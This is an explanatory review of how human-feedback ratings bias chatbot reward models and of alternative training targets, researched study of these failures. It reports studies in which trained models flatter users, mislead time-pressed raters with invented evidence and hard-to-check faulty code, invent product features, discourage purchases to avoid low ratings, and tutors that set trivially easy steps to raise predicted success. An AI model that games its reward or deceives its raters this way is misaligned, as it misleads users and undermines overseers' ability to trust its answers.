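More recent reward models still score sycophantic replies above corrections on a minority of questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies from a language model increased sycophancy on those questions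 and decreased it on the others. Across all the questions, though, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the corresponding model without it.

Researchers need matched pairs of answers to tell whether a bias comes from confounding or from raters' real tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting favoured neither. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

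On average, the features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Much of the bias must therefore have come from training the reward model rather than from what raters want when they see a feature in isolation.

In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the matched pairs, where it came without other advantages. Confounding would produce this pattern, since jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise. When only one answer in the training data contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and the preference for lists was even stronger in the matched pairs. That preference looks real, and more careful comparisons would only confirm it.

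People in this study split about evenly between flattering and neutral answers, while language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing the human raters with these models would have made flattery more successful. But the flattery was fairly crude, with phrases like "your insightful question", so people may still prefer the subtler kind that Sharma and colleagues studied.

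### Confidence and hidden errors

An answer can also win because its style hides its faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write in a cautious or an authoritative manner, then asked paid raters whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request:

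| Style of answer | Share with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters ranked the accuracy of the three styles exactly backwards. Assertive answers had the most errors but seemed to have the fewest. Cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their error count may be biased, but a modest bias wouldn't reverse the order.

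Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward confidence, and raters would have trouble correcting this because they miss the errors that come with confidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, went on to test what happens when a model trains on this kind of feedback. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, which people had ten minutes to check. Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing:

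| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, users' votes on a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the raters wrote.

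These results are weaker than they look, though they became a standard reference for the dangers of human feedback. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so there was no penalty for wrong answers. In those cases, the model could improve only by sounding convincing.

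Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the public-votes reward and the full passages. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but it may not explain that pattern. They did not repeat the programming task, the human study, or the reading task with the other reward.

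The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the finding that raters accepted up to 70% of wrong answers even with the whole passage in front of them. People who are short of time are bad at spotting well-argued mistakes, whether or not ordinary training causes them.

### Correcting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards have dealt with appealing style for longer than most developers have admitted to it. Chatbot Arena, the site behind one of Wen and colleagues' rewards, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by the users' votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described a correction that adds style to the usual formula:

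P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(m_A − m_B) + c(s_A − s_B)]))

Here m is the strength of each model, s is a measure of style such as length, and c is the effect of that style on votes. The site estimates the strengths and the style effect together, then ranks models by m alone. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, a lead of 0.41 in the exponent, and 0.25 of that comes from longer answers. At equal length, it would win 54%.

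Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction for length and formatting, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Dubois and colleagues made a similar correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) to a leaderboard judged by a language model. Before the correction, telling one model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between about 23% and 64%. Afterward, the range was about 42% to 52%.

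The problem became a public embarrassment in April 2025, when Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. It reached second place with long, chatty answers full of emojis, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. Chatbot Arena made its style-corrected ranking the default later that year.

These corrections delete the appeal term, as in the example, and have the same weakness. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception the other missed. The formula can't distinguish that from padding, because it uses votes on whatever answers the models happened to write. Li and colleagues warned that length and quality may be correlated in this way. Correcting for length is reasonable when models pad their answers, but it would be a poor way to compare a careful explanation with a lazy one.

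In September 2026, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues showed in *Too Good to Be Real?* that automatic judges' preferences differ from those of human voters. They collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit, and compared answers only with others to the same question, since a popular question brings votes to all its answers. When they asked language models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, those with more votes tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and very slightly less explicit reasoning. When four language models tried to rank the real answers by votes, their average correlations with the true order were between −0.13 and 0.18.

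The "logic" score in this study measures how explicitly an answer presents its argument, not whether the argument is sound, so a false claim in numbered steps can score well. Users' votes also depend on when an answer appeared and how well known its author is. The results therefore don't establish that the models' ratings reflect substance while users' votes reflect attention-grabbing writing.

When annotators compared answers side by side, they instead preferred a plain AI answer to a matched real one in 60.4% of 134 pairs, even though they found the real answer more human in 93.3% of them. The same person may scroll past a carefully reasoned answer on Reddit but choose it when paid to read it alongside another. People's preferences depend partly on how the developer asks, so there may be no single preference for a reward model to recover.

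### Feeling informed and being informed

A developer might ask raters directly which answer taught them more, but research on education suggests that people are bad at judging this.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in introductory physics classes at Harvard. In one, an experienced lecturer presented polished solutions. In the other, students struggled with the problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. Each student took one class of each kind. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group work, but felt they had learned less from it, by a similar margin. The researchers thought this was partly because a smooth lecture takes little effort to follow, and students take that ease as a sign that they understand.

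Each class was a single session, and students who were new to group work may have disliked it for that reason. Their misjudgement can also change, since many came to think better of the method after lecturers explained the evidence for it. But a rater who spends a few minutes reading two answers is in much the same position as a student leaving a first class.

Teaching evaluations provide evidence from ratings based on a whole term. An influential review from 1981 found a correlation of 0.43 between how highly students rated their teachers and how much they learned. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed it and found that the result depended heavily on small studies with implausibly large effects. In their analysis of 97 comparisons between sections of the same course, the relationship was close to zero. Teachers within one course often differ little, which makes a weak relationship hard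 to detect, and students also rate things like fairness that an exam doesn't measure. The finding shows that ratings don't rank ordinary teachers by how much their students learn, though students may still be able to recognise a terrible teacher.

Irrelevant detail can create the same false sense of learning. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good explanations and bad, circular explanations of psychological findings. Half of the explanations also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing. Non-experts, including students on a neuroscience course, found the explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the bad ones, but experts did not.

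The effect of neuroscience on how people judge explanations has held up fairly well. Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer, but Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that neuroscience and length each contributed separately. They also asked people to choose between a good and a bad explanation, much as a rater does. People usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments and found a mild but reliable effect. It was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience, which is a concern for a training method that relies on side-by-side comparisons. Neuroscience also increased people's satisfaction with an explanation more than it increased how convincing they found it.

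People can misattribute even a feeling of sudden understanding. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people factual claims, some of them false, in which one word was scrambled. People who solved the anagram rated the claim as more likely to be true, particularly if they reported an "aha" moment, although solving it gave them no evidence for the claim. The researchers couldn't assign aha moments at random, so people who had them may have differed in other ways. However, a much larger experiment in 2022 found the same effect with broad claims about life and human nature. A follow-up found that the effect depended on the insight occurring at the same time as the claim.

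People trust the feeling of insight because, in ordinary problem-solving, solutions that come with it tend to be right. None of these experiments used chatbots, but if an answer set up a small puzzle and resolved it just as it made a doubtful claim, the feeling of insight could make the claim seem somewhat more credible. A rater who sincerely called that answer more illuminating would be describing the feeling accurately.

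### Repairs

Developers can ask for separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and enjoyment instead of one overall choice, but a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of the others. Hosking and colleagues paired some questions with answers to different questions and asked raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question. The mismatched answers were no less accurate than the others, but raters marked them down for factual errors as well as irrelevance. It helps to have a different group rate each quality, so that the people who rate enjoyment don't also check the facts. The order of questions also matters, since overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when raters checked for those errors first.

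Even with separate ratings, the developer still has to decide how much each one should count. A rating for "how much did you learn?" will mostly measure how much raters feel they learned. "Does the answer explain why sunsets are red?" is a better question because raters can check the answer for that explanation.

Matched pairs deal well with confounding, at least for qualities someone has thought to vary. Bharadwaj and colleagues used them to correct reward models as well as to test them. They took answers raters had rejected, rewrote them to add one of the five features, and trained reward models to score the rewrites below the answers raters had chosen. The models' disagreement with people's judgements on the test pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

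Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The answer with the feature never won in the added examples, so the reward models learned to penalize lists even where people found them useful. The method lowers a feature's weight in the earlier formula without measuring what that weight should be. That is right for a quality the developer has decided not to reward, but for anything else, people should judge the matched pairs before a reward model trains on them.

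Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The correction wouldn't remove existing sycophancy, and they haven't tested it. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user implies a belief without stating it. The most awkward requirement is that someone has to establish that the belief is false.

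Raters need time and sources to tell an informative answer from an appealing one, not just permission to check facts. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to use Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers for a list of errors. At the typical rate of over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes per pair. Few people can verify a recipe and a news summary in that time. A developer who wants raters to check facts has to pay them by the hour or for each error they find and document.

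Raters can agree with one another without having evaluated the answers carefully. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that the usual checks for agreement won't detect this. For example, raters who are all tired and in a hurry may all choose the confident answer. A better check is to include some answers with known errors, half of them written in assertive prose, and count how many errors each rater finds.

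Paying raters more to check answers would help most with false claims and invented evidence. It would help less with explanations, because a rater who has just looked up why the sky is blue can confirm that an answer is correct but can no longer tell from experience whether it would have made sense to someone who didn't know.

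## Would later, more considered or more expert judgements make a better target?

Paid raters judge an answer minutes after reading it, usually alone and often on a question someone else asked. Better pay and clearer instructions don't change that. Developers could keep human judgement as the training target but collect it later, ask people to reflect first, or get it from experts or from people who usually disagree. They could also write down what a good judge should look for and have another model apply it.

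### Rating an answer after its consequences

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice can rate the advice immediately or after using the television. An immediate rating depends on the buyer's expectations, which the chatbot has just shaped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore propose collecting ratings in hindsight. To avoid the wait, they use a language model to simulate what happens next and show the rater the result before the rater judges the advice.

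In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

immediate value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having an 8K screen, and U(s) is what the purchase is worth in that state. b is the buyer's beliefs after the conversation. The probabilities P come from a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation.

Suppose a buyer needs an 8K screen, no set in the shop has one, and the chatbot claims that one does. Buying that set is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. For a buyer who is 90% sure of the claim, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With a simulator's estimate of 20%, it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the lie scores higher than honesty in immediate ratings but lower in hindsight ratings. The simulator still gives a false claim a 20% chance, but the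 chatbot can't increase that error by sounding more persuasive.

Liang and colleagues tried this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer couldn't. Another language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. Training on the immediate comparisons raised customers' satisfaction but lowered their real benefit, and the chatbot began to invent product features.

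The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots, half with each version, and scored the real benefit of each outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| What the researchers measured | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
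|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although the one trained on immediate ratings gave much worse advice than the one given hindsight training. The benefit of hindsight training also carried over a little to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings.

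The shopping task suits this method unusually well, because whether a screen is 8K has a definite answer. Career advice would need a simulator that could predict outcomes years ahead, and the chatbot would learn to recommend whichever careers the simulator overrates. An explanation of why the sky is blue usually leads to no decision at all, so there is little to simulate. The training comparisons came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real people's immediate ratings would have rewarded the invented features.

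A chatbot could also get good ratings by discouraging people from acting. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating. Similarly, the booking chatbot steered users away from making bookings. Showing people what they missed would help them rate this kind of advice more accurately.

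Developers could wait for real consequences instead, but these depend partly on luck. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home because the chatbot correctly gave a 10% chance of rain may still get soaked and blame the chatbot. Luck averages out over thousands of ratings, so it mostly raises the number needed. Missing replies are harder to correct for, since people who answer a survey weeks later may differ from those who never do.

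### Ratings on reflection

A developer can also ask questions that don't depend on how a decision turned out, such as whether a conversation was worth the time or whether it was the kind of help the person wants to want. It can then train a reward model to predict the answers, as platforms do with their surveys. This is worth doing only if people's considered opinions differ from their first impressions.

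Later judgements do make a better target for conversational warmth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. The researchers made these versions with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it joke, express feelings and show interest in the user more, or subtracted to make it do so less.

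In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions lost about 0.17 points per session and the cool ones gained 0.19. A developer who compared the versions on the first day, as is usual when collecting preference data, would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

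The wording of the question mattered as much as the delay. Over the month, people found the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference indistinguishable from zero. So asking about helpfulness mostly kept warmth from affecting the ratings, at least in this experiment. The ratings still measured how helpful the responses seemed to people, not how much people had learned.

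Wanting and liking also came apart, as they do in research on curiosity. The warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
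| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Wanted it more while liking it less | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the last group as showing signs of dependency. That group also includes users of the cool versions, and warmth added only about one such person for every 23 people. The study measured "wanting" as sadness at the end of a conversation, which rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of that sadness may have been ordinary regret that the study was over. Still, a developer who asks "Would you like to talk again?" could see the answers improve while people enjoy the conversations less, so "Are you glad you had this conversation?" is a safer question.

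Repeated use can also change what people approve of. Using the warm versions for a month made people more interested in AI companions, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A model trained to get considered approval could therefore get it by changing its users' standards. Researchers could check for this by asking people what they want from the chatbot before they start and comparing their later ratings with those answers. They could also survey people who have stopped using it.

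Considered ratings are slow to collect, and there are few of them. If someone gives one rating for a month of 20 conversations, the developer can't tell which conversations led to it. Asking the next day about one randomly chosen conversation ties the rating to that conversation, but the person may still be charmed by it after only a day.

### Experts, citations and interesting ideas

Experts can catch errors that users never discover. A food scientist would reject the claim that reheating makes old rice safe, even if the cook who asked was satisfied with the answer. But experts' time is expensive. They can also forget what a beginner doesn't know, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to write for other experts.

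Scientists have already made millions of judgements of each other's work by citing it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these citations to train a language model to judge research ideas. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers by field and date, and labelled the paper with more citations as the better one. The model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, earning a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how often the most accurate version of this judge chose correctly.

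| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A prediction counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The improvement persisted when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, so the judge wasn't relying only on these cues.

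Tong and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that the judge learned something general about what the community values. The result for peer review supports them. But a judge that predicts online attention about as well as it predicts citations may have learned what gets noticed, which is a different thing from what deserves to be. (The tests used different papers, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

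The researchers next used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model writes several follow-ups to the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

In a group of five ideas, an idea that beats three of the other four earns 0.75. Three other language models, voting together, preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. But a model trained with a judge that had not been trained on citation data reached 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't come from that data. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked. The judge is given only a title and an abstract, so the easiest way to win is to describe a fashionable idea well.

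Citations measure fashion partly because papers on a popular subject have more people who might cite them. Matching papers by field reduces this problem, but a field can have its own fashions. Scientists also cite work to refute it, and they sometimes overlook an important paper for years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the delay, but they define a paper's impact as its expected total citations, so a true but neglected idea counts as having little impact.

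A deeper reason is that people pass on ideas that surprise them. Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, examined well-known theories in sociology and concluded that each had denied something its audience took for granted. Their general form is "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Readers dismiss a theory as obvious if it only confirms their beliefs, and careful work on dull theories goes "unfootnoted".

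Davis gives examples of theories that reverse the common view in opposite directions. Émile Durkheim became famous for arguing that suicide, which looks like an individual act, is a product of society. Sigmund Freud argued that war, which looks like a social event, comes from individual psychology. Since a claim can be interesting whichever way it reverses the common view, being interesting is no guide to its truth. However, Davis studied only theories that had succeeded. To show that contradicting an audience makes a theory famous, he would also have needed to count the contrarian theories that did not become famous.

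A language model could easily learn this form, in which a claim overturns a common belief. "Many people think the sky is blue because it reflects the sea" is a good start to a true explanation. "The sky is really violet" surprises readers just as much but misleads them, because it leaves out how human eyes respond to light. A model can even make up the common belief it overturns. Interest therefore works better for choosing among answers that have passed an accuracy check than as a reward by itself.

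*A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that language models could write engaging mathematics problems once the researchers had filtered out the invalid ones. It also compared models' ratings of how interesting problems were with ratings by people who had studied maths at college and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people, but they didn't reproduce how much people's opinions varied, and they matched people's reasons poorly. A reward based on the models' ratings would probably favour one typical reader's taste.

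Two later papers, *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), aim to learn the taste of individual researchers instead. This allows for differences between readers, but it also gives a model a description of what each person finds hard to resist.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A target can also reward approval from people who rarely approve of the same things. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and others rate the notes. X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

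*Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, introduced the algorithm. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The average rating is μ, and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The term f_u · f_n is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm learns the viewpoints from the ratings alone, so nobody has to state their politics.

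Suppose that 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and that all are equally generous:

| Note | Approval in the larger camp | Approval in the smaller camp | Approval overall | Score after allowing for viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 20% | 76% | 55% |
| Neutral | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A simple vote picks the partisan note, but the algorithm picks the neutral one because its score is the midpoint between the camps, whatever their sizes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler method that ranks items by their lowest approval in any group and would also choose the neutral note.

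Surveys in *Birdwatch* found that people across the political spectrum considered the selected notes more helpful than those an ordinary algorithm chose. But the method also keeps many good notes from appearing. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that it leaves more notes unresolved, and *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement.

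Raters of chatbot answers might disagree mainly about style rather than politics. If some people love vivid writing and others can't stand it, the viewpoint term would capture that difference in taste, and i_n would reflect what both groups valued. This would resemble the leaderboards' correction for length, without anyone deciding in advance which features to correct for. Evidence from political notes doesn't show that it would work, but it seems well worth trying.

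The method can't remove an appeal that everyone feels. If flattery, confidence and suspense please all raters, they raise i_n just as good explanations do. It doesn't remove shared mistakes either, since people of every political view may believe that heating old rice makes it safe. On a disputed question, a model could score well by saying only what nobody objects to, even when the evidence clearly favours one side.

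X's version also allows for only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with two to test whether one is enough. If answers divide people by both politics and style, the model would need at least two. The method also requires each answer to be rated by several people whose other ratings are on record, but an ordinary chatbot answer has only one reader, so developers would have to pay for ratings of a sample of answers and train a reward model to predict the rest.

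### Written principles and an AI judge

A developer can write down principles for what an answer should do instead of collecting new judgements. A language model then compares two answers against those principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of a rater's. A model can also use principles to correct itself. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude critiques and revises its own answers against its constitution during training.

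In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's interest, but accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

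These are sensible goals, but the judge still has to decide which time is "non-beneficial", and may not be able to tell from a transcript. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend tying them to human rights law. That wouldn't settle whether an offer to continue is a teaser, but a narrower principle would, such as "If a fact takes about as few words to state as to advertise, state it." A judge can apply this rule by reading the answer, but can't use any rule of this kind to tell whether the reader understood.

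A principle also has to affect the reward. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec.

AI judges share some human weaknesses and have others of their own. In the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, they chose flattering answers more often than people did. The order of the answers can also affect their choices. In Tong and colleagues' tests, one small model scored 5.3% before training, far below the 25% expected from coin tosses, probably because it mostly chose by position. Training raised this to 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training. Developers can detect this bias by swapping the answers, but there is no equally simple test for a weakness that nobody has thought of.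 Because an AI judge is cheap to run, it can also score far more of a model's answers during training than any group of people could, which gives the model more chances to find such a weakness.

### Comparing the targets

The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Target | Validity as a measure of intellectual value | Cost | Delay | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | Good for decisions with checkable results, poor for most explanations | Low, once a simulator exists | Almost none | Recommend what the simulator overrates, or discourage action |
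| Ratings on reflection | Fair, but misses errors the user never discovers | Moderate | A day to several weeks | Change what users approve of |
| Expert ratings | Good for accuracy, weaker for whether a beginner can follow | High | Hours to days | Write for other experts |
| Citations | Mixed, since they reflect both quality and fashion | Low | Often years | Propose fashionable ideas that sound surprising |
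| Agreement across groups | Good against one-sided tastes, poor against shared errors | High | Hours to days | Say only what nobody disputes |
| Principles with an AI judge | Good for narrow, checkable rules, uncertain for broad ones | Very low | Almost none | Exploit the judge's tastes |

Using expert ratings and ratings on reflection together is helpful because they have different weaknesses. Experts can find the false claim about rice that the cook was happy with, but they may miss that a correct explanation was no use to a beginner, which the cook can report.

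### The charge of paternalism

All these targets can overrule a user's first reaction. A user who enjoys cliffhangers might reasonably ask why a developer should train them away.

The reply given for platform surveys, that users are judging for themselves, also applies to hindsight and reflective ratings. It is weaker when a simulator or a language model produces the rating on the user's behalf, and it doesn't apply when the judgement comes from experts or written principles.

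Another reply is that training sets only what a chatbot does when nobody has asked for something else. OpenAI distinguishes a small number of fixed rules from defaults that users can override. In one of its examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification from the user. Anthropic likewise considers moralising disrespectful. On this view, someone who wants gossip or a cliffhanger can ask for it. But most people leave defaults alone, as the Instagram users did when hiding likes was opt-in. Developers therefore still need good reasons for the defaults they choose.

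The strength of the objection depends on what the user loses. A user loses very little when a chatbot drops a teaser, because the first answer includes the promised fact. A user who asks for celebrity news and gets a lecture on physics loses something they chose. Warmth is a harder case, because people in Kirk and colleagues' study still found the warm versions more engaging after four weeks, and for someone who wants company, that may be most of what they want. Letting users choose the tone, as several companies now do, is better than making every chatbot cold. Their choice still needs checking later, because a month with a warm chatbot can change what they would choose next.

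## Can a model be rewarded for what its reader learns?

Ratings on reflection, expert ratings and written principles all depend on a person or a model judging an answer. A developer could instead test what the reader has learned. People often misjudge how much they have learned, as the physics students at Harvard did, but a test score doesn't depend on their opinion.

### Putting a number on a gain

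Reading may not account for all of a reader's learning gain, the rise in their score between the two tests. Taking a test twice can raise a score by itself, because the first attempt shows people what to look for. To find the gain that reading caused, a developer needs a comparison group that takes both tests but reads something unrelated:

reward = average gain of readers − average gain of the comparison group

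The score can come from a quiz, the accuracy of a forecast, or the payoff from a decision. Gans uses the last of these to value information.

Suppose a developer randomly gives people one of two explanations of why the sky is blue. Everyone takes a ten-question quiz before and after, with some questions about new cases, such as why distant mountains look blue. With made-up results:

| | Plain explanation | Vivid explanation |
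|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Quiz score before | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Quiz score after | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Learning gain | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Because chance assigned the explanations, any benefit from taking the quiz twice cancels out when the developer compares them. Readers still differ a good deal. Let the standard deviation be 2 questions for gains and 1 point for ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

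n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

readers for each explanation. That is about 250 to show that the plain explanation teaches more, but only 63 to show that people prefer the vivid one. With ten readers each, the vivid explanation would come out ahead on the quiz 29% of the time.

Training doesn't need a conclusive result from every comparison, though. A reward model can learn from thousands of explanations with a few readers each, and random errors largely cancel out across them. The bias from a shared taste for vivid writing doesn't cancel out, so a noisy test can still be a better target than a precise rating. But testing is expensive. If each reader costs $2, comparing these two explanations costs about $1,000, and the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small preference-data contract would pay for only 500 such comparisons.

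### Tutors trained on students' success

Most attempts to train models this way have involved maths tutoring, where a program can check the student's answer. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded a tutor for messages that would help the student get the next step right. They collected several possible messages for each point in a conversation, some from human tutors and some from language models. One model predicted the probability y that the student would then reply correctly. Another, GPT-4o, marked the message for good teaching practice, which gave a score r between 0 and 1. The total was

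score = λy + (1 − λ)r

with λ set to 0.5. Pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became preference data for a small language model.

The predicted chance that a student would reply correctly was 65% after the trained tutor's messages, 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the human tutors'. In GPT-4o's ratings of teaching practice, the trained tutor matched GPT-4o.

In one example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and a student has mistaken her revenue for her profit. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost her money and told the student to try again, which had a 33% predicted chance of success. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total (59%). The trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2 (84%).

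Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised its predictions mainly by setting easier tasks. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but the prediction would be even higher for "What is 10 divided by 2?", which would teach this student nothing. The judge's marks for teaching practice discourage such questions, so the method still depends partly on the judge's opinion.

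GPT-3.5 had played the students in the conversations, so it is hard to know how real children would have replied. When two university students ranked the messages by how likely each was to get a correct answer, their rankings barely agreed (0.06, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, waited until the end of the conversation. Their tutor talked to a simulated student about a problem, and the student then attempted it several times. The reward was

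reward = share of attempts that were correct − λ × (1 if a judge objected, otherwise 0)

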